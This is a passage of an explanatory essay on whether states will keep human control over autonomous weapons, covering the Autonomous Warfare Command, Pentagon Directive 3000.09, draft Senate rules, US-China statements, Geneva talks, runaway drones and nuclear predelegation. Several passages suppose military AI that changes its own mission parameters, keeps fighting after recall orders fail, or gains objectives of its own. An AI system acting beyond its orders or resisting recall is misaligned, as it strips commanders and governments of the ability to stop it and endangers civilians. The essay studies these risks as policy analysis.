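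On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which a four-star officer would lead. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." He pointed to Ukraine and said the United States needed large numbers of cheap autonomous systems as well as its sophisticated weapons. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up a component of the command.

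AutoWarCom was still only a plan in mid-October. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and explains that Congress had not yet passed the necessary law. AutoWarCom is separate from a smaller body with almost the same name, which the general in charge of US forces in Latin America set up in April (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

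The Pentagon's budget request may be a better sign of how serious it is. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reports that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 fiscal year, up from roughly $226 million. Altogether, its requests for drones and defences against them total nearly $74 billion. Congress may grant less.

An interim effort called Project Agincourt will move money and buying decisions closer to frontline units. Its leaders told industry on 23 October that the military would choose which systems to buy in bulk based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. The units making these choices will have lost drones to jamming and be short of pilots, so they will probably favour the machine that hits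 most often and see a recall link that nobody used in the exercise as unnecessary.

None of the announced plans takes the decision to use force away from people. But AutoWarCom would give autonomous weapons their own budget, career paths and a general to argue for them. ARI warns that once the military starts buying, programmes gain people with a stake in continuing them, and forces come to depend on the systems they have fielded. It thinks the Pentagon already treats AI adoption as a race in which moving slowly is worse than moving without full safeguards.

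### What players did when their nuclear command was vulnerable

Governments guard command of their nuclear forces most closely, yet some people will hand over even a nuclear launch if they fear losing contact with their forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) found this in the same wargame that showed how readily teams would hack an enemy's nuclear command. The 580 players formed 115 teams, usually of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In one scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

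The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that the enemy could hack theirs, some were told both and some neither. A successful hack would stop its victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Each team wrote a plan, but no opponent responded to it.

No team without a hack of its own used nuclear weapons in either scenario, although many theorists expected vulnerable teams to strike first, before they lost the ability to strike at all. Among players whose teams were vulnerable and had no hack, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained.

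However, many vulnerable teams tried to make sure they could still retaliate after a hack by predelegating or automating the launch. One planned to bring its command system "to an autonomous level". Another gave lower commanders the authority to retaliate if the enemy used nuclear weapons or hacked the command system, and planned to tell the enemy so. A third would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if the country lost the war. Deciding that a war is lost takes political judgment, unlike detecting a nuclear explosion, which a sensor can do. This team would have left that decision to whatever person or machine controlled the missiles.

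Schneider and colleagues found these choices in the written plans but don't say how many teams made them, so it is hard to know how much more common they were among vulnerable teams. The players included students as well as officers and officials, and a three-hour exercise doesn't have the stakes of a real decision. The hack was also deliberately stronger than a real one would probably be. A government that feared such an attack could build several independent ways to reach its forces, as Schneider and colleagues recommend, and leave the decision to humans. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) still describes thinking about when cyber operations cause nuclear instability as full of contradictory assumptions.

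The game does show that the wish to keep command can conflict with the wish to retaliate. The players cared about command, but they gave some of it away because they expected the enemy to take all of it.

### A game between two states

A simple game illustrates how a rival's choices can influence a state's own. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep control of their weapons or delegate it to machines. The numbers are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives A's result first.

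| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 − *c* |
| **A delegates** | 3.5 − *c*, 0 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If only one state delegates decisions to machines, it gains a military advantage and leaves its rival exposed. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out and both have faster, less predictable forces. The letter *c* stands for the harm a delegating state itself expects to suffer from losing control, such as an unwanted attack or a war it cannot stop.

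If B keeps control, A gets 3 by doing the same and 3.5 − *c* by delegating, so delegating pays when *c* is below 0.5. If B delegates, A gets 0 by keeping control and 2 − *c* by delegating, so delegating pays when *c* is below 2. The outcome therefore depends on *c*:

- Below 0.5, both delegate whatever the other does, and each ends up with less than the 3 it could have had.
- Between 0.5 and 2, each keeps control if it trusts the other to do so, and delegates if it doesn't.
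- Above 2, both keep control regardless.

In the middle range, we can calculate how much trust each state needs. Let *p* be the chance A assigns to B keeping control. Keeping control is worth 3*p* to A on average, and delegating is worth 2 − *c* + 1.5*p*, so A keeps control if *p* is greater than (2 − *c*)/1.5. A must be more than two-thirds sure of B when *c* is 1, but only more than 20 per cent sure when *c* is 1.7. Talks such as the AI dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold could help if they gave each side some reason to think the other more likely to keep control.

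The two states needn't have the same *c*, and a reckless state can lead a cautious one to delegate. Suppose A is reckless, with a *c* of 0.3, and B is cautious, with a *c* of 1.5. A will delegate whatever B does. B would prefer that neither state delegated, but once A does, B gets 0.5 if it delegates and 0 if it doesn't, so it delegates too.

If *c* is really 1 but officials who want the system put it at 0.4, the state will delegate even when it trusts its rival completely.

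AI with its own military objectives ought to have a very high *c*, since its makers could lose the war, or the country, to their own machine. In the game, no state accepts AI with a *c* above the upper threshold, but that threshold is 2 only because the result for a state left behind is set at 0. If being left behind meant conquest, worth −5, the threshold would rise to 7, because a state facing conquest would accept much more risk from its own weapons. The game therefore supports confidence in human control only if a government fears losing control more than losing to its rival.

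### Do these pressures reach the aims of the war?

A cabinet can give in to every pressure described so far and still decide what the war is for. Jamming and a shortage of pilots are reasons to let a drone find a tank by itself, but not to let it decide whether the country should be fighting for the province the tank is in. Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?* quotes a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who called the Zaporizhzhia drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects. That description seems right, since the only thing the drone had any freedom over was what to hit at the gas station.

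Time pressure also eases as decisions get bigger. A gunner may have seconds, a brigade commander hours and a cabinet days or weeks. A government might automate the gunner's decision because a person has no time to make it, but that reason doesn't apply to the government's own decisions.

The evidence from Ukraine supports a prediction that states will let machines do more and more of the fighting, but not that states will let them choose the war aims. States might also let machines run whole operations, because a rival that replans every hour could outmaneuver a staff that replans every day. An AI with its own objectives could emerge from such a system by accident.

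The best reply to anyone reassured by this is ARI's argument that the conditions that make autonomy useful also remove the human fail-safe. A drone that needs autonomy because its communications are jammed cannot receive an order to stop. Someone who supervises 30 drones because the army is short of pilots will not notice that one is behaving oddly, particularly if automation bias leads them to trust the screen. ARI adds that software may fail in unfamiliar conditions without giving any warning.

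The danger from small drones is real but brief. The Molniya, the type that hit Zaporizhzhia, runs out of power or hits something fairly soon after launch, whatever its software does. A system that plans a campaign could do harm for much longer, but it would run on computers at a headquarters, where jamming is not the problem and people can physically reach them. The reply is therefore strongest for weapons that are out of contact and can keep operating for weeks.

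Navies have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an undersea drone must operate without orders for long periods if it is to stay hidden. Engineers could program it to surface once a day to check for orders, and to return home if it received no signal. But surfacing might reveal its position, and an enemy who learned of the rule could send the whole flotilla home by jamming one frequency. A navy that feared this would be tempted to program the drones to continue their mission when they received no signal, but then they would keep fighting if a ceasefire order failed to reach them.

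## What have states promised about human control?

A navy deciding what its undersea drones should do when no orders arrive can start with its government's promises. Most military powers have declared that people must stay in control of autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the United States and China reportedly made a similar promise to each other. Two days later, a treaty conference in Geneva put off deciding whether to make rules on such weapons legally binding.

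### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to design autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The phrase could allow weapons that fire without anyone's approval, because an officer's decision to switch a weapon on in a particular place might count as enough judgment.

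Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research must consent, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials review it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The weapon must have passed realistic tests, and its operators must have clear controls for switching it on and off.

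The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask a person before continuing. This requirement bears directly on AI with its own military objectives. For example, undersea drones built to this rule would have a set date to stop sinking ships, even if they mistook a genuine recall order for a fake.

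The directive's exemptions are fairly wide. Guns like Phalanx, which defend a ship under human supervision, don't need the senior reviews as long as they don't target people. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, although lawyers must still examine the weapon. The directive bans no category of weapon, not even weapons that find and attack people. It also doesn't cover software that only proposes targets, so a planning system wouldn't need these reviews.

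The directive may change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He mentioned machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and space-based interceptors that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. Both are sensible to automate, and neither seems to require dropping the limits on time and area. The update that President Trump ordered in June was due in September. Because the directive is only department policy, a new version could abolish the senior reviews without a vote in Congress.

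In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intended. The memo also ordered the "any lawful use" clause at the centre of the Anthropic dispute, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, though it is unclear whether the board could waive the weapons reviews. Hegseth was mostly complaining about slow contracting, certification and data sharing. But the department has now officially accepted some misalignment for the sake of speed, which is part of the trade-off it would have to make to field a fully autonomous system.

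### What Congress might make law

A statute would be harder to waive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. They would write the directive's review process into law and say more about what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, a system would have to:

- allow operators to supervise it
- include a way to intervene or end its operation, and fail-safes that permit manual control
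- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These rules would help a government notice when a weapon had diverged from its orders, and stop it. They would also help investigators, since the committee wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy that adapts, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

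The draft also forbids using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid AI in nuclear targeting. A president could therefore make the final decision himself, as the draft requires, using targets and estimates that came entirely from software.

Support for the rules crossed party lines. They came largely from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the draft also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, to keep authority over lethal force with humans. The draft calls for an off switch on each weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and, according to MeriTalk's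 *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, authorises a separate command for autonomous systems.

Progress on the bill then slowed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed to begin debate on 14 July and that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Democrats who blocked the Senate debate objected to the bill's cost and to the President's military actions involving Iran, so the delay had little to do with AI. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such limits in the final bill. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's budget summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the bill by its Senate number, S. 4784. Both chambers must pass the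 same text and send it to the President before any of these rules binds the Pentagon, and negotiators could remove them before then.

### China and Russia

China has gone further than the United States in asking for a ban, although on a narrower class of weapon. In 2018 its delegation in Geneva said it wanted a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would have left states free to develop and build them. China's 2022 paper then listed five features that defined the unacceptable weapon so narrowly that a ban would have required Beijing to give up almost nothing. China abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024.

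In a very short statement at a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, China's delegate supported "continuous development of rules" and a mandate for further work that everyone could accept, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Neither position commits China to a treaty or rules one out.

Russia was more direct at the same meeting. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons offered big advantages, including for complying with the law of war. He agreed that human control was important but said each state should decide the specific forms and methods of that control. If each state decides this for itself, Russia could say that the people who sent a drone to the gas station in Zaporizhzhia were controlling it, and nobody else would have any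 standing to disagree.

Russia has also preferred a narrow definition. In a 2019 working paper, it described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A drone that blows itself up on its target is arguably ordnance, so the weapon in Zaporizhzhia might not meet this definition.

### What American and Chinese presidents have told each other

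The clearest promise between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a statement that also covered the actions that inform a nuclear decision. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself, not early warning or targeting, and neither side can inspect how the other's leaders would reach that decision.

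Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly went beyond nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The fullest account comes from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who described the agreement on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes three versions from the same interview ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI):

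| Bessent's words | What they would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, however small |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | The conduct of major actions only |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of major operations only |

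If "involved" means approving each shot, the first version would rule out a Phalanx in automatic mode, which neither government can plausibly intend. The third is so weak that the runaway flotilla would satisfy it, because an admiral launched the operation. None of the versions requires states to keep the means of stopping a system. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves every recommendation on the screen is involved without being in control.

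Beijing's account is more general. According to the official news agency Xinhua, cited by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal, and it doesn't mention armed forces. It is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

No document settles the difference, since the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or what counted as a major military action (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and their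 officials could use it to define "major military action".

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, he argued, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. A list of such scenarios would be a good first task for the new channel and would not require either army to reveal its software.

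The understanding is still useful because it gives officials on both sides a sentence to quote when a rival's system, or their own, seems to be running without anyone in charge. But Bessent himself said it would not affect the competition for supremacy in AI.

### What the Geneva experts agreed and what they left out

The Geneva expert group adopted a non-binding text in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting a week later that the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and sets out how people exercise them. It also restricts weapons that cannot comply, calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and covers responsibility when something goes wrong.

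In a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, in den Bosch introduced a draft from that last week that no longer included a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. He had left the paragraph for possible future negotiations because its verb was hard to choose. "Shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, and he feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had. He also softened a rule that had asked for an understanding of the weapon, reasoning that nobody can guarantee understanding, so that it asked only that the weapon be possible to understand.

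Later cuts went further, removing the requirement that weapons be predictable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) had praised this requirement because people who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit them. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version refers only to the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole, and it does not cover design or development.

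France's statement to the preparatory meeting is the most revealing on AI with its own military objectives. France's delegate listed matters that were missing from the agreed text or needed more work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December draft had contained such a limit, which was the nearest thing in the Geneva process to a rule against a machine changing its own orders.

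There is a fairly innocent explanation for its fate. A drone that flies around a storm has changed some parameter of its mission, and a loosely worded rule might forbid that. Turkey seemed to have this in mind when it specified navigation and self-protection in its reading of the rule on missions. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also joined the consensus on the understanding that the text sets no new legal standard, does not require constant human control, and should not become the basis of a treaty. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair question.

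### Who wanted a treaty

The experts left the next step to a review conference of the treaty's members in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one of them could have blocked it because decisions under the treaty need consensus.

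Other governments took positions in between. At the September meeting, France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would settle for less, and Britain mainly wanted to preserve the consensus. India asked for more time to deliberate and noted that states face different security conditions. The United States resisted a treaty but asked for several more years of detailed legal and technical work. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons, which would be useful in itself. Austria had already warned that another mandate for discussion would not solve anything the experts had failed to solve.

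The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. They could recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. The treaty has no protocol setting specific prohibitions for them, as it does for mines and blinding lasers.

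Support looks larger in the UN General Assembly in New York than in Geneva. The Red Cross said in its statement on the conference, reported by Anews, that in October 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. All UN members can vote there, whereas only 128 countries belong to the Geneva treaty. An Assembly vote is also not binding, so a government can support the principle there and still bargain hard over a protocol.

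The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then against one in 2025, after a change of administration. The wording changed a little from year to year, but the American interest in commanding its own weapons presumably stayed the same.

### Why endorse control and refuse to be bound?

A government might refuse a treaty on human control for either of two reasons, and its speeches in Geneva would be consistent with both. It might intend to keep human control anyway, for its own reasons, and object that a treaty would add legal work, disputes over definitions and the risk that a rival would cheat undetected. Or it might want to be free to drop human control if a war goes badly.

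The history of blinding lasers suggests that the great powers don't object to binding rules as such. In 1995 the Geneva treaty's members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban. None of them badly wanted the lasers, so their resistance to binding rules on autonomous weapons probably means that they do want those weapons. Russia says openly that it does, and the Pentagon's budget is evidence that the United States does too.

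About 100 countries have asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but a state's refusal to accept one is only weak evidence about whether it would tolerate AI with its own military objectives. The treaty would mostly regulate how machines select targets. A government could want autonomous weapons and reject the treaty, yet still insist on choosing the aims of a war and keeping the power to recall every machine.

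A much narrower treaty would better test whether governments intend to keep control. It would cover only weapons that nobody can stop or that can change the aims people gave them, and it would expressly allow automatic defence and navigation. A government that intends to keep control would lose very little by signing, while one that wants the freedom to give up control would find reasons not to sign.

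Rejecting the narrow treaty would be much stronger evidence of a state's intentions than rejecting the broad one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to intend to keep human control or to want to drop it. A state that intends to keep control has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting the broad treaty, and one that wants to drop it has a 95 per cent chance. A rejection then raises the probability that the state wants to drop control only from 50 to about 58 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.65). If the chances of rejecting the narrow treaty are 20 and 80 per cent, a rejection would raise that probability to 80 per cent.

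By that standard, the removal or weakening of the mission-parameter limit is a bad sign, but only a modest one, because the draft wording could have covered harmless navigation software. Governments can propose better wording during the two years of work now beginning in Geneva. If the United States and Russia reject a version that clearly permits a drone to fly around a storm, poor drafting will be an unlikely explanation.

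Domestic law offers another test of whether a state intends to keep human control, one that does not depend on trusting a rival. If the Pentagon means to keep supervision and a means of termination in every autonomous weapon, the Senate's rules would only add some paperwork. If it lobbies for waivers, an exemption for a ship's gun with 28 seconds to fire would be consistent with wanting to keep command, but a general wartime exemption from having any means of stopping a weapon would not.

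If a ministry pays to put both a recall link and a fixed stop date on weapons that can fight for weeks, that is better evidence of its intentions than a signed commitment or anything its delegates say in Geneva. Both measures make the weapon less useful in combat. The link adds weight, uses power and makes the weapon somewhat harder to hide, while the stop date prevents it from destroying targets it could have attacked afterward.

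## What have armed forces done when control of a weapon was at stake?

Long before software existed, navies used a weapon they could not call back, the contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it. If its mooring breaks, the mine drifts with the current and can sink a neutral ferry as easily as an enemy cruiser. Governments have since had to deal with runaway drones and with nuclear missiles that might remain usable after the leaders who command them are dead. None of these weapons had aims of its own, but governments still had to decide how much they would give up to keep control of them.

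### Mines that had to become harmless

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05, both navies laid mines off northern China, and loose ones kept killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after the war ended. Governments responded at The Hague in 1907 with a convention, published online by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Under Article 1, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it misses its target.

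The engineering was fairly simple. In one design, the pull of the mooring cable held a switch closed, and a spring opened the switch when the cable snapped. So the convention settled in advance what the weapon would do if control was lost.

The convention took effect in January 1910, but it applied to a war only if every country fighting had joined it. Bulgaria, which fought in the First World War, signed the convention but has no ratification recorded in Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's list of parties. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The article nonetheless concludes that the convention shaped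 the customary law on sea mines.

Live mines have kept breaking loose. In March 2022 Turkish navy divers defused one that had drifted close to the Bosphorus, and Romania dealt with another a few days later. Russia said Ukrainian mines had broken their moorings in a storm, while Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift on purpose.

Navies gave up very little by accepting the rule, because a mine that has drifted away no longer protects the harbour. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what limits they would accept on a weapon that works just as well when nobody controls it.

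### Four runaway aircraft

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a pilotless Hellcat, an old propeller fighter converted into a target drone, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. The drone was heading out to sea when it stopped responding to its controllers. According to The X-Hunters, a group that searches for aircraft wrecks, it then made a climbing turn towards Los Angeles.

Two Scorpion jets took off with orders to shoot down the Hellcat, an unarmed drone, before it could do any harm. They fired 208 rockets and all of them missed, according to an account on the U.S. Naval Institute blog. The jets' automatic aiming system had malfunctioned, and the Air Force had removed the manual gunsights when it installed the system. The rockets set fire to oil sumps, started blazes that threatened an explosives plant, and fell on Palmdale, a town in the desert north of Los Angeles. The Hellcat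 ran out of fuel and crashed in empty desert, doing far less damage than the rockets.

The US Air Force had more success on 13 September 2009, when operators lost control of a Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. An F-15E fighter hit the drone with a Sidewinder missile, and it crashed on a mountainside. According to some later accounts, the missile wrecked the engine, and the operators then regained their link to the drone and steered it into the mountain as it fell.

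The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* gives only one reason for attacking the drone, that it was about to leave Afghan airspace. A spokesman said the order came only after the operators had exhausted every option for regaining control (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*). The drone was approaching Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). An armed American aircraft crashing there could have killed someone, caused a diplomatic dispute or given away its technology, and the public statements don't make clear which of these worried the Air Force most.

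Ukraine shot down one of its own drones over Kyiv on the evening of 4 May 2023 after losing control of it. The drone, a Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, was on a scheduled flight. The air force explained that an uncontrolled drone over the capital could have "undesirable consequences", as Ukrainska Pravda's *Bayraktar drone out of control was shot down over Kyiv* (2023) reports. Air defences fired at it for 15 to 20 minutes before bringing it down, according to The Aviationist (2023).

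Public safety is a believable motive in a city of about three million people, but the early accounts were confused. According to the EurAsian Times, the president's chief of staff first announced that an enemy drone had been destroyed. People watching videos of the incident argued over whether it was friendly fire, and some of those shooting may also have thought the drone was Russian. The air force's explanation is the only official one, and it came after this confusion.

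Russia's case is the least clear. On 5 October 2024 an S-70, a stealth drone the size of a fighter jet, crashed near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine, apparently shot down by an aircraft flying with it. A local Ukrainian official first said that Ukraine had shot it down. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, cites unnamed Russian officials who said that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort destroyed it for safety. But the wreckage contained part of a glide bomb, so the drone was probably on a combat mission, or on a test that doubled as one.

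The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports the more common assumption, that Russia wanted to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands. Only about four prototypes existed, and this one was heading into Ukrainian air defences. If so, shooting it down only partly worked, because Ukrainian investigators soon reached the wreckage. Neither government had officially commented when the BBC published.

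These forces feared where the drone would crash or who would recover the wreckage, and none is known to have feared what it might decide to do. They also gave up little military capability by destroying a drone they could no longer steer, and no commander had to leave a city undefended to do it.

The four cases include only incidents in which somebody decided to shoot, and drones went wrong much more often. Smithsonian magazine noted in 2009 that nearly a third of that year's two dozen or so serious US Air Force accidents involved drones, and most simply crashed. Sometimes nobody intervenes. In March 2022 a Soviet-made Tu-141 reconnaissance drone flew out of Ukraine during the war, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Three NATO countries had a chance to shoot it down and didn't. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it.

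### What happens when the link fails

Armed forces seldom have to shoot down a drone that has lost contact, because engineers give it a lost-link routine, which is a set of stored instructions it follows after a fixed time without a control signal. It might climb to improve reception, then fly to a holding point over empty ground and circle while the crew tries to reconnect. If that fails, it returns to base or goes down somewhere it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

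A routine of this kind should have turned the Reaper back in 2009, according to Christian Fighter Pilot's *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a pilot's blog post based on press reports. The blog isn't a strong source, but its account suggests that both the link and the fallback failed. Both also failed near Washington in August 2010, when a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its link and flew about 23 miles, entering the restricted airspace around the capital. The Navy blamed a software fault for the helicopter's failure to follow the stored procedure. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

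Missiles on a test range carry an explosive charge and a radio receiver so that a safety officer can blow up one that strays. The United States puts these devices on its long-range nuclear missiles for test flights, but not on the missiles it keeps ready for war. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed that nuclear powers add them to operational missiles too, so that a government could abort an accidental or unauthorised launch. The obvious objection was that an enemy who learned the codes could destroy an entire retaliatory strike in flight.

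A timer avoids this weakness because it has no radio for an enemy to exploit. A 1996 protocol to the conventional weapons treaty that governs the Geneva talks requires at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

The United States, Russia and China have all accepted that protocol. It is the best precedent for a binding rule that weapons operating without supervision must shut down by a set date, although armies had their own reason to agree, since their soldiers might later need to cross the same ground.

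### Always and never

A mine can safely stop working when nobody controls it, but a nuclear deterrent that did the same would give an enemy a reason to attack the people who control it. Nuclear weapons must always be ready to fire when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. In his statement to the Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained that measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

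Suppose, to use invented numbers, that only the president can order retaliation, and that he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and staying in contact. If any of seven commanders can give the order instead, each with the same independent chance, the chance that at least one can do so is 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99 per cent. But suppose also that each person with this power has a one in 1,000 chance each year of using it wrongly. Over 20 years, the chance of a wrongful order is about 2 per cent with one person and about 13 per cent with seven.

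Safety devices inside the weapon involve a similar trade-off. The physicist Sidney Drell described how American designers put two independent barriers, known as strong links, in the path of the electrical signal that arms a warhead. Each has less than a one in 1,000 chance of letting a stray signal through in an accident, so the chance that both fail is below one in a million. But both must also let an intentional signal through for the warhead to work. If each had a 1 per cent chance of blocking that signal, again an invented figure, about 2 per cent of warheads would be duds.

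Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that civilian control adds a further requirement. A general might launch on good evidence of an attack and still do something the president would have forbidden.

### Eisenhower gives permission in advance

American presidents responded to the fear of a surprise attack by giving the military advance authority to use nuclear weapons, which is called predelegation. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, advised President Eisenhower to grant this authority for firing nuclear-tipped weapons at Soviet bombers, because an attack would leave too little time to ask for permission. Eisenhower did so in April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The panel considered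 these warheads fairly harmless to people on the ground, since firing all of them would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb.

Eisenhower then delegated authority well beyond air defence. An authorisation of May 1957 and the detailed instructions that followed allowed a few top commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for the president to decide. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the conditions, which included a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. That assault did not have to be nuclear, so the general in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a Soviet tank offensive.

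Eisenhower was uneasy about giving this authority to a local commander, which he thought "would be getting pretty far out". He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. Only six or seven commanders were to read them, and he asked the Pentagon to brief those commanders in person so that they would all understand the letter and spirit of the document in the same way. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or his successor.

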